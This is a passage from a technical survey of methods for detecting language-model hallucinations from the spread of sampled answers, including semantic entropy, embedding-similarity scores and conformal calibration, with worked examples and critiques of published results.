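$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

The entailment model receives each answer together with the question, because "1889" alone is not a statement. In the example, "It was finished in 1889" and "In 1889" are grouped with "1889", while "1887" and "1891" each form a separate group. The group probabilities are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so the semantic entropy is 0.95 nats, compared with 1.61 nats when entropy is computed over the answer strings.

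Comparing each answer with only one member of each group reduces the number of comparisons. Grouping ten answers takes nine comparisons if they all have the same meaning and 45 if they all have different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues used an entailment model with 1.5 billion parameters and considered the computation it required small compared with that of generating the answers.

The counting version, called discrete semantic entropy, needs no token probabilities. The other version weights each answer by its sequence probability. Suppose the three 1889 answers have sequence probabilities that add up to 0.6, and the 1887 and 1891 answers have probabilities of 0.1 each. Dividing by the total of 0.8 gives group probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the entropy falls to 0.74 nats.

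The division is also necessary because Farquhar and colleagues normalise sequence probabilities by length. Each answer gets the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so three answers, each with a mean of 0.7, would give their group a "probability" of 2.1. They acknowledge that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. In their tests, the counting version performed about as well.

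In the last step, the 2023 paper instead averaged $-\ln p(c \mid x)$ over the groups, weighting every group equally. In the example, this gives 1.24 nats, more than the highest entropy that three groups can have (ln 3, or 1.10). Aichberger and colleagues argue that this estimator lacks a theoretical justification and report that the ordinary entropy formula predicts errors better. Farquhar and colleagues also use the ordinary formula.

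### Results on models from 2022 and 2023

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model's answers formed an average of 3.89 groups for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right. Using the number of groups as the score gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, but only 0.66 on CoQA.

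Farquhar and colleagues published a larger test in *Nature*. They aimed to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and elementary mathematics.

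For every question, the model wrote one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4 judged whether it matched a reference answer. The model then wrote ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and the researchers computed semantic entropy from these. The model wrote all its answers in full sentences, without seeing the passages that contained the correct answers.

| Measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
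| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings, normalised by length | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its best answer being true after it is shown its own sampled answers, usually with labelled examples. This measure performed better with larger models, so its disadvantage might be smaller for later models. Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

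The table has no score based on the probability of a single answer. In later tests by Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, the NLL of one greedy answer performed slightly better on average than semantic entropy from ten samples. The *Nature* results therefore show that semantic entropy outperformed the other measures tested, but not that repeated sampling is necessary.

Whole paragraphs are harder to group, because two biographies can agree on one fact and differ on another. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the text into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the score for the claim was the average semantic entropy over its questions.

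This method ranked false claims better than a version of P(True) did, and better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. But it required 18 extra answers per claim and was tested on only 150 claims.

### What the score depends on

A small sample can miss a meaning altogether. If a model gives one meaning a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, the true entropy is 0.50 nats. But all the answers will share one meaning 33% of the time with five samples and 11% of the time with ten, which makes the estimate zero. Estimating entropy from counts also makes the score coarse. With five answers it has only seven possible values, one for each pattern of group sizes, so many questions get the same score. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough, though semantic entropy's advantage over length-normalised string entropy grew as they drew more.

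A higher temperature makes the samples more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. A user who changes the temperature should still choose a new entropy threshold, because temperature affects the entropy.

Errors by the entailment model can create or hide disagreement. Kuhn and colleagues checked its judgments of equivalence against 300 hand-labelled answers and found an accuracy of 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Even at this accuracy, errors accumulate because forming a group can take several comparisons. If ten answers share a meaning and each of the nine comparisons has an independent 95% chance of being right, there is only a 63% chance that all ten end up in one group. If one answer is wrongly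 split off, the score rises from 0 to 0.33 nats.

Two-way entailment puts a full date and the year alone in different groups, even when either would answer the question. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser matching rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. The order of the answers can then affect the score. For example, "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998" both match "1998" but contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, all three answers join one group, but if it comes last, they form two.

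Semantic entropy also works best when a question has only one right answer. If a user asks for a novel by Jane Austen and the model names five different ones, the score is 1.61 nats, the same as for five different guesses at a date. That score is a sign of error only for the date, because all five novels can be right answers.

### Steered sampling and single-pass probes

Ordinary sampling finds an unlikely meaning only by chance. Semantically Diverse Language Generation (SDLG), the method of Aichberger and colleagues, searches for alternatives deliberately. It gives an entailment model the same answer twice, which the model should classify as entailment. It then calculates how the embedding of each token would have to change to turn the result into a contradiction. This gradient and the language model's probabilities provide three scores:

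- The attribution score measures how much a token contributes to the meaning of the answer.
- The substitution score measures how closely replacing it with a particular other token follows the direction that leads to a contradiction.
- The importance score is the probability that the language model gives to the replacement at that point.

In the sentence "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" keeps the meaning, while replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes it. SDLG makes a high-scoring substitution and has the language model write the rest of the answer.

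Counting these alternatives like ordinary samples would exaggerate the uncertainty. SDLG therefore weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the model, $p$, to its probability under the steered procedure, $q$:

$$p(c \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y^{(n)} \in c]\, \frac{p(y^{(n)} \mid x)}{q(y^{(n)} \mid x)}$$

Suppose the model gives 1889 a probability of 0.9 and 1887 a probability of 0.1. Ten ordinary samples miss 1887 about 35% of the time. If steering produces each year half the time, ten samples miss it about 0.1% of the time. Each 1889 answer then has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each 1887 answer has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so a sample with five of each gives estimates of exactly 0.9 and 0.1.

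Aichberger and colleagues report that SDLG outperformed existing methods on several question-answering tasks and needed less computation. But SDLG can only detect uncertainty already in the model's distribution. If the model gives 1887 a probability of 0.0001, a steered sample may contain it, but its weight is so small that the entropy stays near 0.001 nats.

Drawing five to ten answers also takes roughly five to ten times as much compute as generating one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid this by predicting semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally for each token. For training, they sample ten answers to each question, compute the semantic entropy and label it high or low. A logistic regression then learns to predict this label from a single hidden state.

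Training such a probe doesn't require knowing the right answers. The hidden state can come from the end of the answer or from the last token of the question. In the second case, the prediction is available before the model writes anything.

Kossen and colleagues tested the probes on four question-answering datasets, with models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi-3 families. On new kinds of questions, the probes detected errors better than probes trained directly to predict correctness, but not as well as full sampling. They argue that semantic entropy should be easier to read from a model's hidden states than truth, because it is a property of the model, while truth depends on outside facts. The probes need access to those hidden states.

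The savings matter because collecting the samples or hidden states often takes most of the computation needed to detect errors, according to *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. How well a method worked in the benchmark also depended on the task and the model, so results on short factual questions may not apply to other uses.

### Errors that a model repeats

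The main objection to these scores is that they miss confident errors. The argument has five steps:

1. Semantic entropy depends only on how one model distributes its probability over meanings.
2. It uses the sizes of the groups and ignores what the answers claim.
3. For some questions, the model puts nearly all its probability on a right answer.
4. For other questions, it puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer.
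5. The group sizes are then the same, so both kinds of question get the same score, and no threshold can separate them.

Drawing more samples does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same distribution. A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would have the same limitation.

The second premise limits the objection to scores that measure only the spread of a model's answers. A classifier that also takes the text as input can learn that a model makes many errors on certain topics, and P(True) uses the model's response to a further question. These methods can detect some confident errors, but they aren't guaranteed to. Comparing the answers with those of other models also adds outside information.

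A model can repeat the same wrong answer across samples. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers per question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. For about 12% of the questions the model got wrong, all ten answers were identical. This figure excludes cases where the model repeated the same error in different words.

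Semantic entropy is zero for these wrong answers, so at best they tie with right answers. Even if the score ranked all the other wrong answers perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.94. A selective predictor using this score could reject these errors only by rejecting every answer.

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address consistent errors. They also argue that confabulations were a main type of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a classifier that could in principle detect other types. This is weak evidence, since the classifier had only 400 training examples per dataset and may have been poor at detecting errors of any kind.

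Li and colleagues try to make a model's confident errors less common by training it further. One version of their method fine-tunes the model on several wordings of the same correct answer. Another uses direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer a varied list of correct answers over a repetitive one. The training varies only the wording, but it is meant to make answers differ in meaning too when the model is uncertain.

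The table averages their results over three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The AUROC column covers TriviaQA, SQuAD and the open version of Natural Questions, and the accuracy column covers only TriviaQA.

| Training | AUROC of semantic entropy | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 64.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.736 | 55.2% |
| Varied wordings | 0.749 | 58.5% |
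| Preference for varied lists | 0.746 | 65.8% |
| Varied wordings, then preference | 0.761 | 58.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about half of the largest gain, so greater variety can't explain all of it. Both ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning on varied wordings also made the models less accurate on TriviaQA. The AUROC figures in different rows therefore describe different sets of errors, and some of the improvement may come from new errors that are easier to detect. Preference training alone raised the AUROC by 0.034 without reducing average accuracy on TriviaQA.

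Fine-tuning on varied wordings led the system to accept fewer wrong answers, but it still accepted many. With a threshold that accepted 80% of right answers, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on Natural Questions and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD. Li and colleagues attribute weaker AUROC results on Natural Questions to questions with several valid answers, which semantic entropy puts in separate groups.

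### Repeated errors in long responses

In a long response, one error can lead to others, because every new token depends on the text so far. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied this in Qwen3 models, using a Claude model with web search to check each claim. In responses with both supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% after a supported one.

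Chakrabarti argues that a model's own uncertainty can't reveal this danger. The argument compares the model's next-token probabilities $p_M$ with those of a stronger model, $p_O$. With $\delta = \ln p_M - \ln p_O$ for a token drawn from the first model,

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_O)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The variance depends on the stronger model, so $p_M$ alone isn't enough to calculate it. The same is true of any comparison with a second model, and the first model's entropy could still predict the variance. Both rose at the first unsupported claim, but the entropy then halved within one token, while the spread of $\delta$ took three to five.

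The direct evidence comes from a test of semantic entropy that compares the first unsupported claim in a response with those that directly follow another unsupported claim.

| Model | Semantic entropy, first claim | Semantic entropy, following claims | Reduction | Number of claims, first / following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 28% | 763 / 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 31% | 737 / 2,754 |
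| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 34% | 708 / 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 34% | 650 / 1,448 |

Chakrabarti concludes that semantic entropy does not detect the later claims. Across all four models combined, these outnumber the first claims by nearly four to one, and the ratio falls from 6.0 for the smallest model to 2.2 for the largest.

The test includes no supported claims, so it has no AUROC and does not show that the score is blind to false claims. If supported claims in the same part of a response have even lower entropy, the score could still rank the false ones correctly. Chakrabarti leaves open how detectors would compare directly on these claims.

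The low scores may also result from how the test computes semantic entropy. It takes 25 responses to the original prompt and classifies each as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The score is the entropy over these three classes. If 24 responses never mention the subject of the claim and one supports it, the entropy is 0.168 nats, almost exactly the average for following claims in the largest model. A low score may therefore mean that the claim concerns a detail the other responses left out. The question-based method that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies reduces this problem by asking about each claim directly.

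The 25 responses also start from the prompt, so they may not contain the earlier false claim. The argument is about the model's uncertainty after writing that claim, which these responses can't measure. A direct test would sample new continuations from the same point in the response and use them to compare the scores of supported and unsupported claims.

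## Embedding similarity between sampled answers, and what it misses

Sentence embeddings give every pair of answers a similarity score, so a program can average these scores without grouping the answers. The average is simple to compute, but the method relies on two answers having embeddings that are far apart whenever they cannot both be right.

### How an encoder learns similarity

A sentence encoder often produces its embedding by averaging the vectors that a pretrained network computes for the tokens of a text. Developers then train the encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, such as paraphrases or questions with their answers. In contrastive training, the other texts $b_j$ in the same batch serve as mismatches. For a text $a$ with partner $p$, training lowers the loss

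$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{\cos(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\cos(a,b_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and there is one mismatch. If the partner has a cosine of 0.9 and the mismatch 0.7, the loss is only 0.018. If both have a cosine of 0.9, the loss is 0.69. Over many pairs, this moves texts with similar meanings together and others apart, so cosine similarity comes to track meaning.

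The loss depends only on whether the partner is closer than the mismatches in the batch. Most mismatches are about other topics, so an encoder can achieve a low loss by recognising the topic. Training therefore does little to separate "finished in 1889" from "finished in 1887" unless the data include such pairs as mismatches.

### Semantic embedding uncertainty

Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, proposed semantic embedding uncertainty (SEU), which is one minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings $e_i$ of $M$ sampled answers:

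$$\mathrm{SEU}(x) = 1 - \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

It needs only the text of the answers. The encoder runs once per answer, whereas an entailment model runs on pairs.

The table is a similarity matrix for the five Eiffel Tower answers, with invented cosines.

| | 1889 | In 1889 | It was finished in 1889 | 1887 | 1891 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
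| In 1889 | | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| It was finished in 1889 | | | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1887 | | | | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1891 | | | | | 1 |

The cosines of the ten pairs of different answers add up to 8.5, so the average is 0.85 and SEU is 0.15. If the last two answers were also "1889", SEU would be 0.09. But five full sentences that all give 1889 in different words, with an average cosine of 0.80, would score 0.20, which indicates more uncertainty than the 0.15 for answers that give three different dates.

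A perfect encoder for this purpose would give every pair of equivalent answers a cosine of 1 and every other pair a cosine of 0. SEU would then be the share of pairs that are not equivalent, which is 0.7 in the example.

### The case against two-way entailment

Grewal and colleagues argue that two-way entailment is too strict. They give the example of two answers to a question about the main function of mitochondria: "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body". The entailment model did not classify the answers as entailing each other, perhaps because only the second mentions the body. Semantic entropy would therefore put them in separate groups, although both answer the question and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.974.

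In all three of their examples, both answers are acceptable. The examples therefore show that entailment can separate answers that belong together, but they do not show that cosine similarity separates answers that conflict. The looser matching rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies would also partly address this problem.

Grewal and colleagues tested SEU on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. They took questions from TriviaQA, NQ Open (the open version of Natural Questions) and the natural-question part of Flan, a collection for instruction tuning. Each model gave five short answers per question at a temperature of 0.5. SEU's AUROC was at least as high as those of semantic entropy and two measures based on token probabilities in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

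For NQ Open, they also reported how many answers each method accepts. They set each threshold to maximise the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

| Model | Right answers accepted: SEU | Right answers accepted: semantic entropy | Wrong answers accepted: SEU | Wrong answers accepted: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.7% | 65.4% | 26.1% | 16.6% |
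| Phi-3.5-mini | 75.7% | 66.7% | 22.0% | 17.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.5% | 55.7% | 32.9% | 22.6% |

SEU accepted 9 to 18 percentage points more of the right answers than semantic entropy did, but also 5 to 10 points more of the wrong ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the model is right and how serious an error is. Suppose Llama answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. At these rates, SEU would accept 311 right and 156 wrong answers, so about 33% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Semantic entropy would accept 262 right and 99 wrong, or about 27% wrong. A user who wants few errors might prefer semantic entropy, or lower the SEU threshold.

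Fewer right answers are accepted with semantic entropy than with SEU, and Grewal and colleagues take this as evidence that semantic entropy overestimates uncertainty. SEU's higher AUROC may instead come partly from its finer scale, because semantic entropy computed from five answers gives many questions the same score.

The correctness labels are also weak. An answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, then combines the fractions of the two texts that the sequence covers. If the reference is "31 March 1889", the wrong answer "31 March 1887" matches two of three words and scores 0.67, so it counts as right. If the reference is "1889", the seven-word answer "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889" scores only 0.25 and counts as wrong. Asking the models for brief answers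 reduces the second kind of error but not the first. Grewal and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may not suit longer answers, and they did not test larger models.

### A version that needs only one answer

Amortised SEU (ASEU) replaces the sampled answers with samples from a distribution over meanings, which the program computes while the model writes a single answer.

The method assumes that each text has a hidden vector $z$ that represents its meaning. A small network reads the language model's internal representation of the text $x$ and produces a normal distribution $q(z \mid x)$. Another small network tries to reconstruct the text's sentence embedding $e$ from $z$. Training minimises

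$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\ln p(e \mid z)$$

The divergence keeps $q$ close to a standard normal distribution $p(z)$, and the other term rewards accurate reconstruction. After training, the method no longer needs the external encoder. At each step $t$ of the answer, it draws several vectors from $q$ and computes their average pairwise cosine similarity, $S_t$. The raw score is one minus the median of $S_t$ over the whole answer, and the method then adjusts this score for length.

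If $q$ has mean $\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of many dimensions $D$, two draws have a cosine of about

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + D\sigma^2}$$

The score is therefore low when the mean is large compared with the spread. It measures how precisely the network can predict an embedding, which may differ from how much the model's answers would vary. A single normal distribution also has only one peak, so it cannot represent a choice between two separate answers.

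Grewal and colleagues fine-tuned the three models for this purpose on TriviaQA and tested them on the other two datasets. ASEU had a higher AUROC than the length-normalised log-probability of a single answer in all six combinations of model and dataset. It generally did worse than SEU with five answers, although the two were comparable for Mistral. The comparison did not include the unnormalised NLL of a greedy answer, which requires no training and which Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter found competitive with sampling. ASEU also lacks one of SEU's practical advantages, because it needs access to the model's internal states.

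To check the learned vectors, they compared the means of $q$ for three questions. The means for "What is the capital of England?" and "What is the biggest city in the UK?" had a cosine similarity of 1.00, which fits their shared answer, London. The mean for a question about Australia's capital still had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with each.

### Differences that matter for truth

Similarity in meaning is a matter of degree, but a one-word difference can make an answer false. Researchers test encoders against human similarity ratings. On a common scale from 0 to 1, a rating of 0.6 means that two texts are roughly equivalent, but some important information differs or is missing. An encoder that reproduced these ratings perfectly could therefore still give two answers a high similarity when only one is right.

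#### Numbers

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions. Each question had two possible answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers were "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". An encoder passed if the question's embedding was closer to the answer that met the condition.

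Across 18 number formats, the encoders chose correctly 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56% and smaller ones 51%. The best single result was 74.2%, for NV-Embed-v2 on numbers such as 0.8. On four-digit whole numbers the average was 50.0%, and no encoder exceeded 52.3%.

A year is also a four-digit number, so the result suggests that encoders may handle "1889" and "1887" poorly. But Deng and colleagues excluded questions about dates, and their task is harder than SEU's. Their test requires an encoder to place a question about "over 15%" closer to 20% than to 5%, whereas SEU only requires it to place two different numbers apart. An encoder could therefore fail their test and still separate the two years.

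Vectors can also contain numerical information that cosine similarity barely reflects. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether numbers could be recovered from the embeddings of individual tokens. Older word vectors such as GloVe encoded magnitudes up to 1,000 accurately, while BERT, which splits words into pieces, encoded them less accurately. A trained classifier can pick out the dimensions relevant to the number, but cosine similarity combines all the dimensions, most of which have little to do with it.

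#### Negation

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Hongliu Cao, 2025) provides more direct evidence on negation. It compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the sentence closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both a cosine of 0.95. BGE-base, one of the eight, gave a cosine of 0.88 with the paraphrase and 0.96 with the negation. With BGE-base, two sampled answers that contradict each other in this way would have an SEU of 0.04, lower than the 0.12 for two that agree.

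Cao repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Among pairs rated above 0.8, which people considered almost equivalent, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner in 23% of cases. Among pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they did so about half the time.

An entailment model has an advantage here because its training includes contradictions as a separate class. Cao proposes correcting the embeddings instead. Cosine similarity sums a contribution from each dimension, so Cao uses examples of a text, a paraphrase and a negation to find the dimensions that separate paraphrases from negations, and gives those dimensions more weight. This considerably improved how the embeddings handle negation. Cao keeps the original weights for other tasks, such as finding texts on the same topic, which require different information.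 SEU's user would also have to choose weights, but may not know in advance whether the sampled answers will differ by a negation, a name or a number.

#### Names, details and long answers

An encoder that averaged fixed word vectors would ignore word order, so "Edison sued Tesla" and "Tesla sued Edison" would have the same embedding and an SEU of zero. Modern encoders take context into account, so they can separate the two sentences. The distance between the embeddings depends on whether training penalised such confusions.

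Embedding similarity handles added correct detail better than two-way entailment does. In one of Grewal and colleagues' examples, two descriptions call mammals warm-blooded animals with hair, and the second adds "like humans and dogs". The pair failed two-way entailment but had a cosine similarity of 0.927. Similarity could also stay high when the added detail is false, since "like humans and lizards" would change the sentence just as little.

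In long answers, the shared text can hide an error. Suppose the encoder averages sentence vectors of equal length, and an answer has ten sentences whose vectors are at right angles to each other. A second answer differs in one sentence, whose vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the one it replaces and is at right angles to the other nine. The two answers then have a cosine of (9 + 0.9)/10 = 0.99, so SEU is 0.01. Even if the new sentence had a cosine of 0 with the original, SEU would be only 0.1. Splitting the text into claims, as Farquhar and colleagues did for semantic entropy, avoids this dilution but requires more computation.

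*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested embedding-based detectors of false answers in systems that retrieve documents before they answer. The false-positive rate was 0% on artificially constructed errors, but 50% on biographies by GPT-3, 88% on responses from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and 100% on a set of ChatGPT errors. The paper concludes that cosine similarity and entailment are insufficient for detecting plausible errors. These detectors did not compare repeated samples, so the rates do not apply directly to SEU. Still, the rates show why tests with obvious, constructed errors can make embeddings look more reliable than they are.

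### Choosing an encoder and a threshold

The same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different encoders. For sentence pairs that people rated as very dissimilar, most of the encoders in Cao's study gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave values between 0.6 and 1. The cosines still rose with the human ratings in every encoder.

This matters less for SEU than for methods that group answers. If one encoder's cosines were an increasing linear function of another's, SEU would rank questions in the same order and have the same AUROC. Only the threshold for accepting answers would need to change. A grouping method also needs a cosine threshold to decide which answers share a meaning, and an unsuitable value changes the groups.

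Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) measured this effect in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* for a method that groups answers by embedding. They varied the maximum average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) at which two groups could merge.

| Largest distance for merging | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 |
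| 0.70 | 0.65 |

A low limit on embedding distance splits paraphrases into separate groups, while a high one merges contradictory answers. The best value came from labelled data, and a poor choice lowered AUROC by up to 0.18.

The encoder made almost no difference in their tests. With Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was between 0.855 and 0.860 for MiniLM, MPNet, E5 and BGE. E5's result is hard to explain if the distance limit stayed at 0.35. That limit merges groups with an average cosine above 0.65, which by Cao's measurements would include most unrelated sentences. Karimi and colleagues do not report a separate limit for E5.

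### Languages other than English

An encoder must also work in the language of the answers. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy in five languages. They replaced the entailment model with LaBSE, an encoder designed to work across languages, and grouped answers whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.75, a threshold that native speakers helped choose. The table averages results over four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions about the capitals, countries and official languages of places.

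| Language | Accuracy on capitals | AUROC, capitals | AUROC, countries | AUROC, official languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| German | 64% | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy detected errors less well in other languages than in English on questions about capitals and countries, but about equally well on questions about official languages. The models' accuracy fell much more than the AUROC. This is somewhat reassuring for people who use the models in languages other than English, although an AUROC of 0.59 is not far above chance.

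The study cannot show how much of the decline comes from the encoder because it did not compare LaBSE with an entailment model, and its correctness labels were less reliable outside English. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. For questions about capitals, people agreed with this label for 90% of the English answers they checked and for 80% to 82% in the other languages. Most of the labeling errors outside English were correct answers spelled differently, such as two ways of writing Kingstown in Bengali. If LaBSE also treats spelling variants as different answers, it will overestimate uncertainty in these languages.

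Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better than semantic entropy in every language. On capitals, one of them had an average AUROC of 0.80 in English and 0.70 in Urdu. These classifiers were trained on labelled answers in the same language, and their AUROC fell sharply when they were trained only on English. Embedding-based grouping needs such labels only to choose a threshold.

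### Embedding groups with conformal calibration

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold that guarantees a stated error rate, provided that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Karimi and colleagues combine it with embedding groups in a method called Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy (ACSE):

1. Sample ten answers, embed them and merge nearby ones into $K$ groups.
2. Assign each answer partly to every group. The share for group $k$ is proportional to $(1 + \cos(v_i, c_k))/2$, where $v_i$ is the answer's embedding and $c_k$ is the centre of the group.
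3. Average the shares over all answers, take the entropy of the result and divide it by $\ln K$. The score $u$ then lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if there is only one group.
4. Raise the score if the groups look fragile, for example because the largest one is small or loosely packed.
5. Answer only if the adjusted score is below a threshold from the calibration data.

The adjustment multiplies the odds $u/(1-u)$ by a factor $\lambda$ between 1 and 2. Karimi and colleagues illustrate it with a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in nine answers and Canberra in one. In their example, the average shares are 0.87 and 0.13, and the score $u$ is 0.55, just below a threshold of 0.58. A $\lambda$ of about 1.33 raises the score to 0.62, which is above the threshold, so the system declines to answer.

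The formula for partial assignment would rarely produce those shares, because they require a cosine of about −0.9 between the two groups, far below what encoders usually give. With a cosine of 0.2, the average shares would be 0.60 and 0.40 and the score 0.97, almost the same as the 1.00 for an even split. In practice, then, the score would mostly distinguish questions with one group from questions with several. ACSE also cannot detect a confident error when all the answers fall in one group. If all ten answers were "Sydney", the score would be zero before and after the adjustment, because multiplying odds of zero has no effect.

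On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, ACSE had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. In a separate timing test with Llama-3-8B, ACSE took 5.47 seconds per question, compared with 0.86 seconds for a single answer. Sampling took 4.21 seconds, and the embedding steps and scoring took the rest.

The threshold comes from calibration questions that the model answered correctly. For a tolerance $\alpha$, it is the value below which a share $1-\alpha$ of their scores fall. The theorem then guarantees

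$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{the answer is right}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the system should accept at least 90% of right answers. This guarantee does not limit how many wrong answers the system accepts, so a system that accepted every answer would also satisfy it. If a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and the system accepts 450 of the right answers and 200 of the wrong ones, the guarantee holds, but 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. The paper's abstract claims a bound on the error rate among accepted answers, which the theorem does not provide.

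Karimi and colleagues also measured that error rate and report 4.4%, 8.8% and 17.8% for tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. These figures are below the tolerances, but other results in the same test do not fit the stated rule. A larger tolerance lowers the threshold, so the system should accept fewer answers. Instead, the reported share of answers accepted rises from 55.4% to 89.4%, while the share of right answers accepted falls from 97.1% to 83.5%. Moving a single threshold on one score cannot raise one share and lower the other, so the measured error rates are weak evidence that the method controls errors.

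The encoder's weaknesses also affect the calibration through the correctness labels. Karimi and colleagues count an answer as right if its embedding is close enough to that of a reference answer. If the encoder places "1887" close to "1889", an answer with the wrong year is labelled correct, and a mixture of the two years counts as agreement in the uncertainty score. The test would then record a wrong date as a confident, correct answer.

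## Graph, kernel and geometric measures of embedding spread

Semantic embedding uncertainty (SEU) averages the similarities between all the sampled answers. Researchers have proposed many other ways to summarise these similarities or the embeddings behind them. Some estimate how many different meanings the answers have, while others measure how far apart the answers lie or how much space they enclose. The measures differ mainly in how they treat small differences between answers, which can come from a change of wording or of fact.

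### One similarity matrix, five scores

Suppose a model gives four answers to a question. The first two have the same embedding, and so do the last two. The cosine similarity is 1 within a pair and $s$ between the pairs:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & s & s \\ 1 & 1 & s & s \\ s & s & 1 & 1 \\ s & s & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

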